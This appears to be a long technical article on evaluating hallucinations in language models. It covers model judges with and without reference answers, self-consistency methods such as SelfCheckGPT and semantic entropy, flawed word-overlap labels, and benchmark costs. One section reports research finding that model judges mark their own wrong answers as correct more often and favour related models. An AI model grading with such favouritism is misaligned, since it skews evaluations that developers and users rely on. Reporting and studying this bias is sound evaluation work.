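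The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 50 to 60 responses per style (24.6% is 14 out of 57), so chance could partly explain their own ranking of the styles, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Complex wording had less effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of responses written in simple language and 4.4% of those written in complex language, which is not a significant difference. The experiment did not test fluency itself, because nearly all the responses were fluent.

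Another part of the study suggests that a bad overall impression affects people's judgement of the facts. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. This made the response irrelevant but didn't make its facts less true, yet the crowdworkers marked such responses as factually wrong more often.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google rather than rely on memory, so this was nominally a knowledge-grounded evaluation. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a crowdworker would have spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven types of error. Many probably looked up very little. Readers with no access to a search engine would presumably do no better.

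A separate group rated the overall quality of the responses from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did, and more assertive responses tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Ratings of overall quality are therefore a poor substitute for a count of factual errors.

### Giving a model judge the answer

The cleanest way to measure how a missing reference affects a model judge is to have it grade the same responses with and without one. MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark in which a model judge scores chatbot conversations, already gave the judge reference answers to help it grade maths and reasoning questions. GPT-4 had written these answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the 40 answers and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

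Krumdick and colleagues corrected these answers and added 160 business and finance questions, with answers written by professionals. Six models answered the questions, and human experts marked a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the models then graded the responses with either no reference, their own answer as the reference, or the expert's answer as the reference.

The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, a two-rater version of the kappa statistic. A value of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The columns separate questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

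| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges were only slightly better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them an expert's answer largely fixed this, and the small Qwen model then agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without a reference. GPT-4o's own answers did not help as references on the questions it had got wrong, where its kappa was 0.13. The experiment tested correctness, so it counted calculation errors as well as false statements about the world.

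References still matter for newer judges. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the computed verdicts 99.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for Qwen3-14B and 85.0% for Qwen3-8B. Removing the key reduced agreement far more than switching judges did.

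Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with claims that people had checked against documents. Three judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, graded 1,100 claims with and without the documents. Having the documents raised their balanced accuracy from between 56.5% and 58.7% to between 77.5% and 79.5%. Opus cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest judge but was hardly more accurate without the documents.

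This result follows partly from the task itself, because general knowledge cannot tell a judge what a particular document contains. A more knowledgeable judge should do better on public facts, because it can answer more of the questions itself. The best current models' scores on AA-Omniscience suggest that they could judge many answers that GPT-4o could not. But the questions a strong judge gets wrong are often the ones that the models under test get wrong too.

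The evidence on general quality is more modest. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose which of two responses human annotators preferred. The models averaged 72.3% accuracy with a standard prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a reference response from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and detailed instructions on how to use it.

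Some of that gain came from the instructions. The researchers' prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, and an older prompt that simply included GPT-4o's response reached 74.0%. The human preferences also reflected things like following the request and avoiding padding, so the improvement doesn't show how many more false statements the judges would catch.

### References that make judging worse

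A correct reference can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 56.5% without the article and 76.9% with it. When they gave the judge both the article and a good human-written summary, balanced accuracy fell to 61.8%. The judge had started flagging sentences that the article supported but the human summary didn't mention.

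HaluEval's questions each have only one right answer. Giving the judge that answer raised its balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%, while giving it the supporting facts instead raised it to 85.2%. A single reference answer works well for "When did the Forth Bridge open?" but badly for "Tell me about the Forth Bridge", because a good response to the second could include hundreds of different facts.

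A judge without a reference answer may create its own. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge rejected 54% of HaluEval's correct answers when it saw the questions, but only 20% when the questions were hidden. They suggest that seeing a question prompted the judge to form its own answer and use it as the standard. HaluEval's lopsided answer lengths may also have contributed to the difference, since a one-word answer such as "Conservative" gives a judge very little to find wrong when it can't see the question.

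### When the judge overrules the reference

*Judging Against the Reference*, the January 2026 experiment with altered reference answers, shows the opposite failure, in which the judge has a reference but follows its own knowledge instead. For one question about goalkeepers, the researchers replaced the original reference answer, Gianluigi Buffon, with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge's instructions were to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted Joyce John II as an answer and rejected Buffon.

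On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements like this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the altered reference and half matched the original, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, and GPT-4o may have come close to doing that. *Judging Against the Reference* found that, across the judges, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the altered reference.

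GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Training models to reason before they answer may explain much of the difference. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons first fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. But prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its drop from 49 points to 66. Current judges are probably much less prone to this failure than GPT-4o, but testers who use older or smaller judges to save money are likely to encounter it.

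The altered references were false, but a judge could react in the same way to a reference that is true and newer than its training data. Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Which country has the most people?" and the reference answer is India, which overtook China in 2023. A judge whose training data end before then may treat China as correct and reject "India", even though it matches the reference, in which case the test would penalise a model for being up to date.

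The danger is probably greatest for facts that stayed the same for many years and then changed. Judges followed altered references more reliably when the question was about something that changes often, perhaps because they had no strong prior answer. They also did so more reliably when the replacement was plausible, though GPT-4o still fell sharply on SciQ in that case, to 77.1%.

Before running a benchmark, a tester can look for such conflicts by submitting each stored answer to the judge as though a model had written it. The judge should accept all of them, so any question whose stored answer it rejects needs checking.

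A judge's tendency to overrule the reference answer is useful when that answer is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong references and found that, in some cases, a judge detected the mistake and graded the response correctly. But to reliably overrule only the wrong references, a judge would have to be able to answer the questions correctly itself.

### How judging errors can reverse a ranking

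A judge that makes many mistakes might still rank models correctly, depending on how its mistakes are spread across the models.

Let *p* be the true share of a model's responses that contain hallucinations. The judge catches a share *s* of those responses, which adds *sp* to the observed rate. The remaining 1 − *p* of the responses are fine, but the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of them, which adds *f*(1 − *p*). The observed hallucination rate *q* is therefore:

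*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

In this invented example, the judge is much better at catching model B's errors than model A's.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True hallucination rate (*p*) | 20% | 15% |
| Share of hallucinated responses caught (*s*) | 50% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 5% | 5% |
| Observed hallucination rate (*q*) | 14% | about 18% |

Of 1,000 responses from A, 200 contain hallucinations. The judge catches 100 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, for a total of 140. Of 1,000 responses from B, 150 contain hallucinations. The judge catches 135 of them and wrongly flags about 43 of the other 850, for a total of about 178. Ranking by these totals would put A ahead of B, even though A hallucinates more often.

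The difference in *s* doesn't need to be this large. B looks worse than A whenever the judge catches more than 65% of B's hallucinated responses. False alarms can also reverse the order. If the judge caught 90% of each model's hallucinated responses, but its false-alarm rate was 5% for A and more than 10% for B, B would again look worse.

Rearranging the formula shows when the order is safe:

*q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

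If *s* and *f* are the same for every model, and *s* is greater than *f*, a model with a higher true rate has a higher expected observed rate, but the expected gap between models is smaller than the true gap. If the judge caught 50% of both models' hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 5% of their other responses, the true gap of five points between A and B would appear as 2.25 points. A test with a few hundred responses could easily miss a gap that small.

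The solar-cell study shows how much the observed rate can vary between judges that have the answer key. Its published figures imply that about 20.5% of the answers were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 20.1% of them correct, but Qwen3-8B marked 32.5% correct, mainly because it accepted 17% of the wrong ones.

The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study may be a real example of judges reversing an accuracy ranking. If the researchers' labels are right, the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive responses that the least accurate style looked like the most accurate. Judges could rank two models on a leaderboard in the wrong order for the same reason if the models differ in tone.

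Testers can't assume that *s* and *f* from one study apply to another. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found judges too lenient in experiments covering three languages. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate the general quality of responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges' scores clustered near the top of the scale and changed between repeated ratings.

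Kumar and colleagues' judge made the opposite mistake. Without the news articles, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences in the summaries. The prompt listed types of error to look for, and an error counted if the judge reported it in any of three runs. A judge given a list of possible errors will probably report more errors than one that only gives a score.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for both kinds of judging error in its estimates instead of treating the verdicts as true. Testers who have a labelled sample can also use it to estimate *s* and *f* and correct an observed rate.

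### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge is especially likely to catch a larger share of some models' errors than of others' when it is one of the models under test. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference. Giving the judge an expert's answer as the reference narrowed the gap.

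Favouritism could explain this pattern, but so could ignorance. A judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it failed to answer correctly, and it judges answers to those questions badly no matter which model wrote them. Other models' wrong answers include some to questions the judge can answer. A fairer test would compare the judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

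Separate evidence points to real favouritism. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that judges recognise and prefer text they wrote, and later work linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, judges should also favour models trained on data similar to their own. *Judging Against the Reference* cites studies in which judges favoured closely related models.

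Testers without references have the most difficulty avoiding this problem when they evaluate the newest models. A judge from the same company may favour those models, while an older judge from another company may lack the knowledge to catch their mistakes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* warns that self-preference can distort comparisons between models, and that a newly released model may be better than the judge grading it.

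### Requests without a reference

The main advantage of this method is that it works on almost any request. A farmer might ask a chatbot how to turn a small dairy farm into a vegetable farm over three years, given the farm's size, slope and debts. Nobody has written a reference answer to that question, and a search would find evidence for only some of the claims in a response. A judge can still notice that the plan's costs don't add up, or that it schedules a crop's harvest before its planting.

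A judge can also reject wildly implausible claims. If a response said that the Forth Bridge was 2,500 kilometres long, the judge could tell that the number was wrong without knowing the real length (about 2.5 kilometres).

Kumar and colleagues' results support this use. They sorted 49 types of error by whether a judge could find the evidence in the response itself or only in outside material. When given the outside material, the judge found on average ten percentage points fewer of the errors that were entirely visible in the response, partly because of odd results on two sets of translations. It found 21 points more of the errors that depended entirely on outside material.

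But many hallucinations contradict nothing else in the response. When Kumar and colleagues added a check for internal contradictions to a judge without access to the source, false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of real errors the judge found fell from 65% to 30%.

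## SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy: comparing a model's answers with one another

A self-consistency check compares several answers from the model under test instead of relying on a judge's knowledge. A language model chooses each piece of text at random, favouring likelier options. If it has learned a fact well, nearly all the probability falls on the right answer, so that answer recurs across samples. If it has learned the fact poorly, the probability is spread over several plausible answers, and each sample may contain a different one.

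In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. They call wrong answers that vary with random sampling *confabulations*. Kim and colleagues use that word in almost the opposite sense, and would call the sotorasib error a *semantic illusion* because some samples contain the right answer.

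### SelfCheckGPT: scoring each sentence

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied the idea to whole passages. The tester keeps the model's first response, draws several more, and compares each sentence of the first response with each new one. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists ways to make this comparison, including counting short runs of words, using a small model trained to recognise contradictions, and prompting a language model.

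The prompt version worked best. It asks a model whether a sampled passage supports the sentence, and records 0 for yes and 1 for no. The sentence's score is the average over all *N* samples:

score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *N*

In the Forth Bridge example, all five new responses gave 1890, so the sentence about the opening date scores 0. Two of the five named Thomas Bouch as the designer and three named someone else, so the sentence about Bouch scores 3/5, or 0.6.

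Counting words takes less computation. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, estimates how often each word of a response occurs across the samples, counting very similar words together, and gives rare words a high score. This method requires no judge, but a rare word can be accurate.

The original test used 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators labelled each sentence, and SelfCheckGPT matched their labels better than the other methods tested, including some that used the model's word probabilities. The limitations described in the paper include sentences that mix true and false content, and the amount of computation the prompt version needs. Checking a ten-sentence response against twenty samples takes 200 separate comparisons.

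True details that the model doesn't always mention are another problem. Suppose the first response correctly adds that the Forth Bridge carries two railway tracks, but none of the other samples mentions the tracks. No sample supports the sentence, so it could score as badly as a made-up one.

### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues developed a method that works most naturally for answers making a single point. The tester samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the *semantic entropy* is:

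*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. This version counts answers, while another weights them by the probabilities the model assigned them. The two perform about equally well.

Suppose ten answers to "Who designed the Forth Bridge?" fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats.

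| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 7 Bouch, 2 Fowler and Baker, 1 Arrol | 0.80 |
| 7 Fowler and Baker, 2 Bouch, 1 Arrol | 0.80 |
| 10 Bouch | 0 |
| 10 Fowler and Baker | 0 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so its result is the same whichever group is right. If the model gives the user its most common answer, a warning at 0.80 nats would be useful in the first row and a false alarm in the second. Ten identical wrong answers give 0 nats, so they produce no warning.

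Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google queries and mathematical word problems, using models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now very old. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across the 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers.

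They also adapted the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. Two samples of a biography may cover different parts of a life, so comparing them directly would confuse differences in topic with uncertainty about the facts. Instead, a model split each biography into claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. For the bridge, the question might be "How many railway tracks does the Forth Bridge carry?", and a model that had learned the answer would repeat it even if most of its descriptions left the tracks out.

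### How word overlap inflated the results

Neither method needs a reference to score an answer, but researchers need one to test the scores, because they have to know which answers were wrong. SelfCheckGPT's evaluation depended on human labels, and many later evaluations have used stored answers. Any fault in those labels or answers carries over into the detector's measured performance.

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how large the effect can be. It tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to about 11,600 questions from three datasets. It graded every answer both with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that earlier detection papers had often used, and with GPT-4o mini, which judged the answers by meaning.

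ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the response and the stored answer. If that sequence has *L* words, the response *m* and the stored answer *n*, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Following earlier work, the researchers counted any response that scored below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the stored answer is "1890" and the response is "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", the score is 2/7, or 0.29, so the correct response counts as a hallucination. No response of six or more words can reach 0.3 against a one-word stored answer. A false response can also score above 0.3. If the stored answer is "Sir John Fowler", the response "Sir John Rennie" scores 0.67.

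Word overlap therefore tends to label long answers as hallucinations, so a detector that merely gives long answers higher scores will seem to work. EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal states vary between samples, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For semantic entropy, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under its own probabilities, and effective rank is another measure based on internal states.

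| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, model judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore did better than semantic entropy on both models when the labels came from word overlap, but worse on both when they came from the model judge. Word-overlap labels did not inflate every method's score, since semantic entropy and perplexity did slightly better on Llama with the judge's labels.

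The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 45.9%, comes from perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the drop divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. Even 31% understates the loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

To check the labels, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the model judge labelled as hallucinations. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers. On the full datasets, the judge agreed that 73% of the answers ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong for Llama, and 63% for Mistral. Four other automatic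 measures, including the newer BERTScore, were worse than ROUGE-L at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Counting words as a detector

Wrong answers in these experiments tended to be longer than right ones, so the researchers also tried length alone as a detector. This time they put five example answers in the prompt and used the judge's labels. The average length of the sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The length of a single answer reached 0.671 and 0.693.

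Length therefore did worse than semantic entropy on average, but it achieved 81% of semantic entropy's advantage over guessing for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A new detector should at least beat length. Length would be useless on questions whose answers all have the same form, such as years, since "1889" and "1890" are the same length.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any content. With four repetitions, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964. A paper could have wrongly reported this increase as an improvement in the detector.

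Even with good labels, detection scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) argues that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. In one example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the matching metric and on whether annotators marked errors by character, word, name or sentence. So the gap between the original 0.790 for semantic entropy and the 0.712 for Mistral in *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't by itself show that the method has become less effective.

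### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues warned that semantic entropy doesn't help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on science and trivia questions. They took a model's main answer, drew 15 more, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors where the answers differed in meaning.

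Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which the model repeated. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tended to look more reliable than the right ones, since some of the right answers did vary.

This is largely because Tan and colleagues selected these errors by requiring the samples to agree. Methods that don't compare samples also got worse, which is more informative. When a model assessed whether its own answer was true, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and from 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

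Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve. The largest model compared had 72 billion parameters and is well behind current ones, so the trend may not hold for the most capable models.

Faulty reference answers could explain part of the trend. Tan and colleagues labelled models' answers by comparing them with reference answers. If the reference is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer in every sample will be counted as making a self-consistent error. This should happen more often with better models because they answer more questions correctly.

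A second model can help, because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this with a detector trained on the first model improved the results on self-consistent errors in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The method still needs references for training, which requires labelled answers. CrossCheckGPT, a related method, compares the answers of different models directly.

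Neither approach protects much against a mistake that the models share. In the HalluLens example, a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Another model with the same cut-off would probably agree, and so would every further sample from either model. Misconceptions common on the web have the same effect, because the models have learned from many of the same pages.

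### Disagreement without error

Answers can also vary when all of them are correct. If someone asks for the name of a bridge in Scotland, a model might name ten different real bridges in ten samples. That gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten answers. The question about where the Obamas met, which SimpleQA excluded, has the same problem on a smaller scale, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would fall into separate groups.

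Answers that differ only in precision can also end up in different groups. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. A looser rule would fix this case but could hide a real disagreement about the day.

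Abstentions also need separate treatment. If five samples give 1890 and five decline to answer, the entropy is 0.69 nats, even though no sample contains a hallucination. The entropy could still be a useful warning to a user deciding whether to look something up.

### Why a low score doesn't mean an accurate model

Many of these problems matter less when the tester compares answers from one model under fixed settings. An answer with high entropy is then more likely to be wrong than one with low entropy, and AUROC measures how consistently this holds. Comparing the average entropy of two models is much less reliable, because one model's answers can vary more than the other's for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

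The simplest such reason is the sampling *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely option. Suppose three possible answers differ in a single token and have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 91%, 7% and 2%. If the sampled answers fall into groups in these proportions, the entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.35 nats, although the model and its most likely answer are unchanged. At a temperature of zero, the model would give that answer every time and the entropy would be 0.

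Using the same temperature for every model doesn't solve the problem, because training can also concentrate a model's probabilities on one answer, whether or not that answer is true.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A gets 30 wrong, but its samples agree on every question. Model B gets only ten wrong, but its ten samples per question split seven, two and one among three answers on those questions and on 20 others where its main answer is right. A's average entropy is 0 nats and B's is 0.24, so ranking the models by lowest entropy puts A first, although it makes three times as many errors. B's scores are also more useful to its users, since checking the 30 uncertain answers would uncover all ten mistakes, whereas A's scores would flag none of its errors.

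### The same question on different days

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, scores factuality and consistency separately. Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the report, its team set out benchmark answers to 22 questions and annotated the models' repeated responses by hand. The questions ranged from simple factual queries to ones about voter ID and asylum support.

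Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive civic questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, and in one of them a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A consistency check could miss these errors, because a chatbot could repeat the same one every day for ten weeks.

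If a chatbot's answers differ from one day to the next, that is weaker evidence of guessing than differences among ten answers sampled in one minute. If the government changes a benefit rate on a Monday, a reliable chatbot should give a different answer on Monday than on Sunday. Answers may also change because of new search results or an update to the model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, combines repetition with known right answers. It tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four related tasks. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

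The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They all scored 100% when one success per family was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

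This fall is partly arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent attempts will get all four right only 89% of the time. The exam also over-represents tasks that models get wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't measure how often these models fail on everyday requests.

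Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model repeats every time. If a model miscounts the mugs in the same way on every attempt, its semantic entropy is 0 nats, the same as for a model that always counts them correctly. The exam marks all of those attempts wrong because it compares each one with the right answer, four.

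## What references and labels cost

A tester pays for a stored answer once and can then use it to grade any number of models. Human verdicts on responses have to be paid for again with every model, because each model writes different responses. Search-based checkers such as SAFE don't need stored answers, but they have to gather new evidence for each response.

### Who did the work

Benchmark papers tend to report how much work people did rather than what it cost. The table includes two benchmarks related to FACTS Grounding that Cheng and colleagues describe: FACTS Multimodal, which has questions about images, and FACTS Parametric, which has closed-book questions. The counts exclude work on questions later dropped from the benchmarks.

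| Benchmark | Who did the work | Amount | Price or time | Can testers reuse it for a new model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, general set | Thirty labellers | 15,000 judgements on 5,000 responses | – | Not to measure its hallucination rate |
| SimpleQA | Question writers and checkers | At least 9,652 answers to 4,326 questions | – | Yes |
| FACTS Grounding | Prompt writers | 1,719 prompts with documents | – | Yes |
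| FACTS Multimodal | Rubric writers | 1,522 lists of facts | – | Yes |
| FACTS Parametric | Three checkers per question | At least 6,312 checks | – | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | A GPT-5 agent, with human review | 6,000 questions | – | Yes |
| FActScore, human labels | Freelance fact-checkers | About 500 biographies, 17,000 claims | $4 per biography | No |
| SAFE | A language model with Google Search | One response at a time | $0.19 per response | Only the method |
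| HalluHard, human check | Two postgraduates | 10 responses, over 120 claims | About 10 hours | No |
| HalluHard, automatic judge | GPT-5-mini with search | The same 10 responses | $0.11 for searches, plus the model's fees | Only the method |

HaluEval's labels all describe responses by one version of ChatGPT. To measure another model's hallucination rate the same way, Li and colleagues would need another 15,000 judgements. The old labels are still useful for testing detectors.

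SimpleQA took a similar amount of work, but nearly all of it can be reused to test new models. The question writers also graded four model answers for each question they kept, 17,304 in total, to make sure the questions were hard. After that, grading is automatic. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the automatic grader on two.

Writing a rubric for FACTS Multimodal takes more thought than writing a short answer. For a photograph of a mural showing the first nine letters of the alphabet, the annotator listed four essential facts, including that the yellow H and I spell "hi". The annotator also noted that the artist's name appears in black below the mural. One model covered all four essential facts but failed because it described a white signature inside the mural. Once the rubric is written, a model judge can apply it to every new model.

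AA-Omniscience's GPT-5 agent saves most of this labour, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its wording could suit models from the GPT-5 family.

### Prices for long answers

FActScore's freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so the $4 price of labelling a biography bought 10 to 16 minutes of work. Each biography had about 34 claims, which left less than half a minute per claim. Min and colleagues saved some time by giving the same annotator all three systems' biographies of one person. They estimate that labelling their larger set of 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost $26,000. The paper's conclusion gives $65,000 instead, which doesn't match the price of $4 each.

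In the LongFact paper, Jerry Wei and colleagues put SAFE's cost at $0.19 per response, about a twentieth of FActScore's human price.

HalluHard's claims take longer to check because the annotator has to understand an academic paper first. Fan and colleagues report about ten hours "for both annotators", which could mean ten hours each or ten hours between them, so one person spent between 30 and 60 minutes on each response. At FActScore's wages, that time would cost between $7.50 and $25.

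Searches for their automatic judge cost about one cent per response, and the rest of its cost is fees for GPT-5-mini. It costs about a third as much as a judge that uses OpenAI's own web search, and it agreed with the annotators three percentage points more often on whether a source supported a claim. It also extracted three valid claims that both annotators had missed.

A full HalluHard run checks 600 programming responses and up to 4,500 claims per model. At the postgraduates' speed, checking the claims alone would take one person about 190 to 375 hours.

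### When a reference pays for itself

Suppose a tester runs *m* models on *n* prompts. Creating the reference costs *F*, grading a response against it automatically costs *g*, and having a person judge a response without it costs *h*. The reference costs *F* + *nmg* in total and human judgement costs *nmh*, so the reference is cheaper when:

*m* > *F* / (*n*(*h* − *g*))

With invented figures of *F* = $30,000, *n* = 1,000, *g* = $0.02 and *h* = $4, the break-even point is about 7.5 models.

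| Models tested | Reference and automatic grading | Human judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30,020 | $4,000 |
| 7 | $30,140 | $28,000 |
| 8 | $30,160 | $32,000 |
| 36 | $30,720 | $144,000 |

The last row uses the number of models in the first AA-Omniscience paper. A public leaderboard passes the break-even point easily, while a company choosing between two chatbots may never reach it.

The break-even point depends much more on the price of human judgement than on the price of automatic grading. Even if automatic grading cost $0.19 per response, as it does with SAFE, the reference would pay for itself with the eighth model. At the rate Hosking and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, roughly $0.40 per response, the break-even point is about 79 models. But those crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors, and the formula leaves out accuracy, so it can make cheap human judgement look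 like better value than it is.

The same applies to a model judge working alone, which might also cost $0.02 per response and needs no reference. Using a reference can never be cheaper than that, so the reason to pay for one is that it makes the verdicts more accurate.

Repeated sampling needs no reference either, but the model under test has to answer every question several times. In one SimpleQA experiment, Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more often right. Doing this for the whole benchmark would take 432,600 answers per model.

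With every method, the evaluator also pays for the tested model's answers. AA-Omniscience's published "cost to run" covers only these answers, not the grader. Jackson and colleagues keep the cost down by running each model once, since ten repeated runs of a sample of models gave almost identical scores.

### Costs after the first version

Finding and fixing mistakes adds to the initial price. SimpleQA's estimated error rate implies about 130 faulty questions, and finding them all would mean paying someone to answer the 3,326 questions that the third person didn't check. FACTS Parametric let its checkers correct faulty items, but another annotator then had to approve each correction.

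Facts also change, so reference answers can go out of date. Cheng and colleagues kept a question in FACTS Search, a set of questions meant to require web search, only if three people all judged its answer unlikely to change within five years. This reduces the need for updates, but it excludes questions people often ask, such as who runs a particular company.

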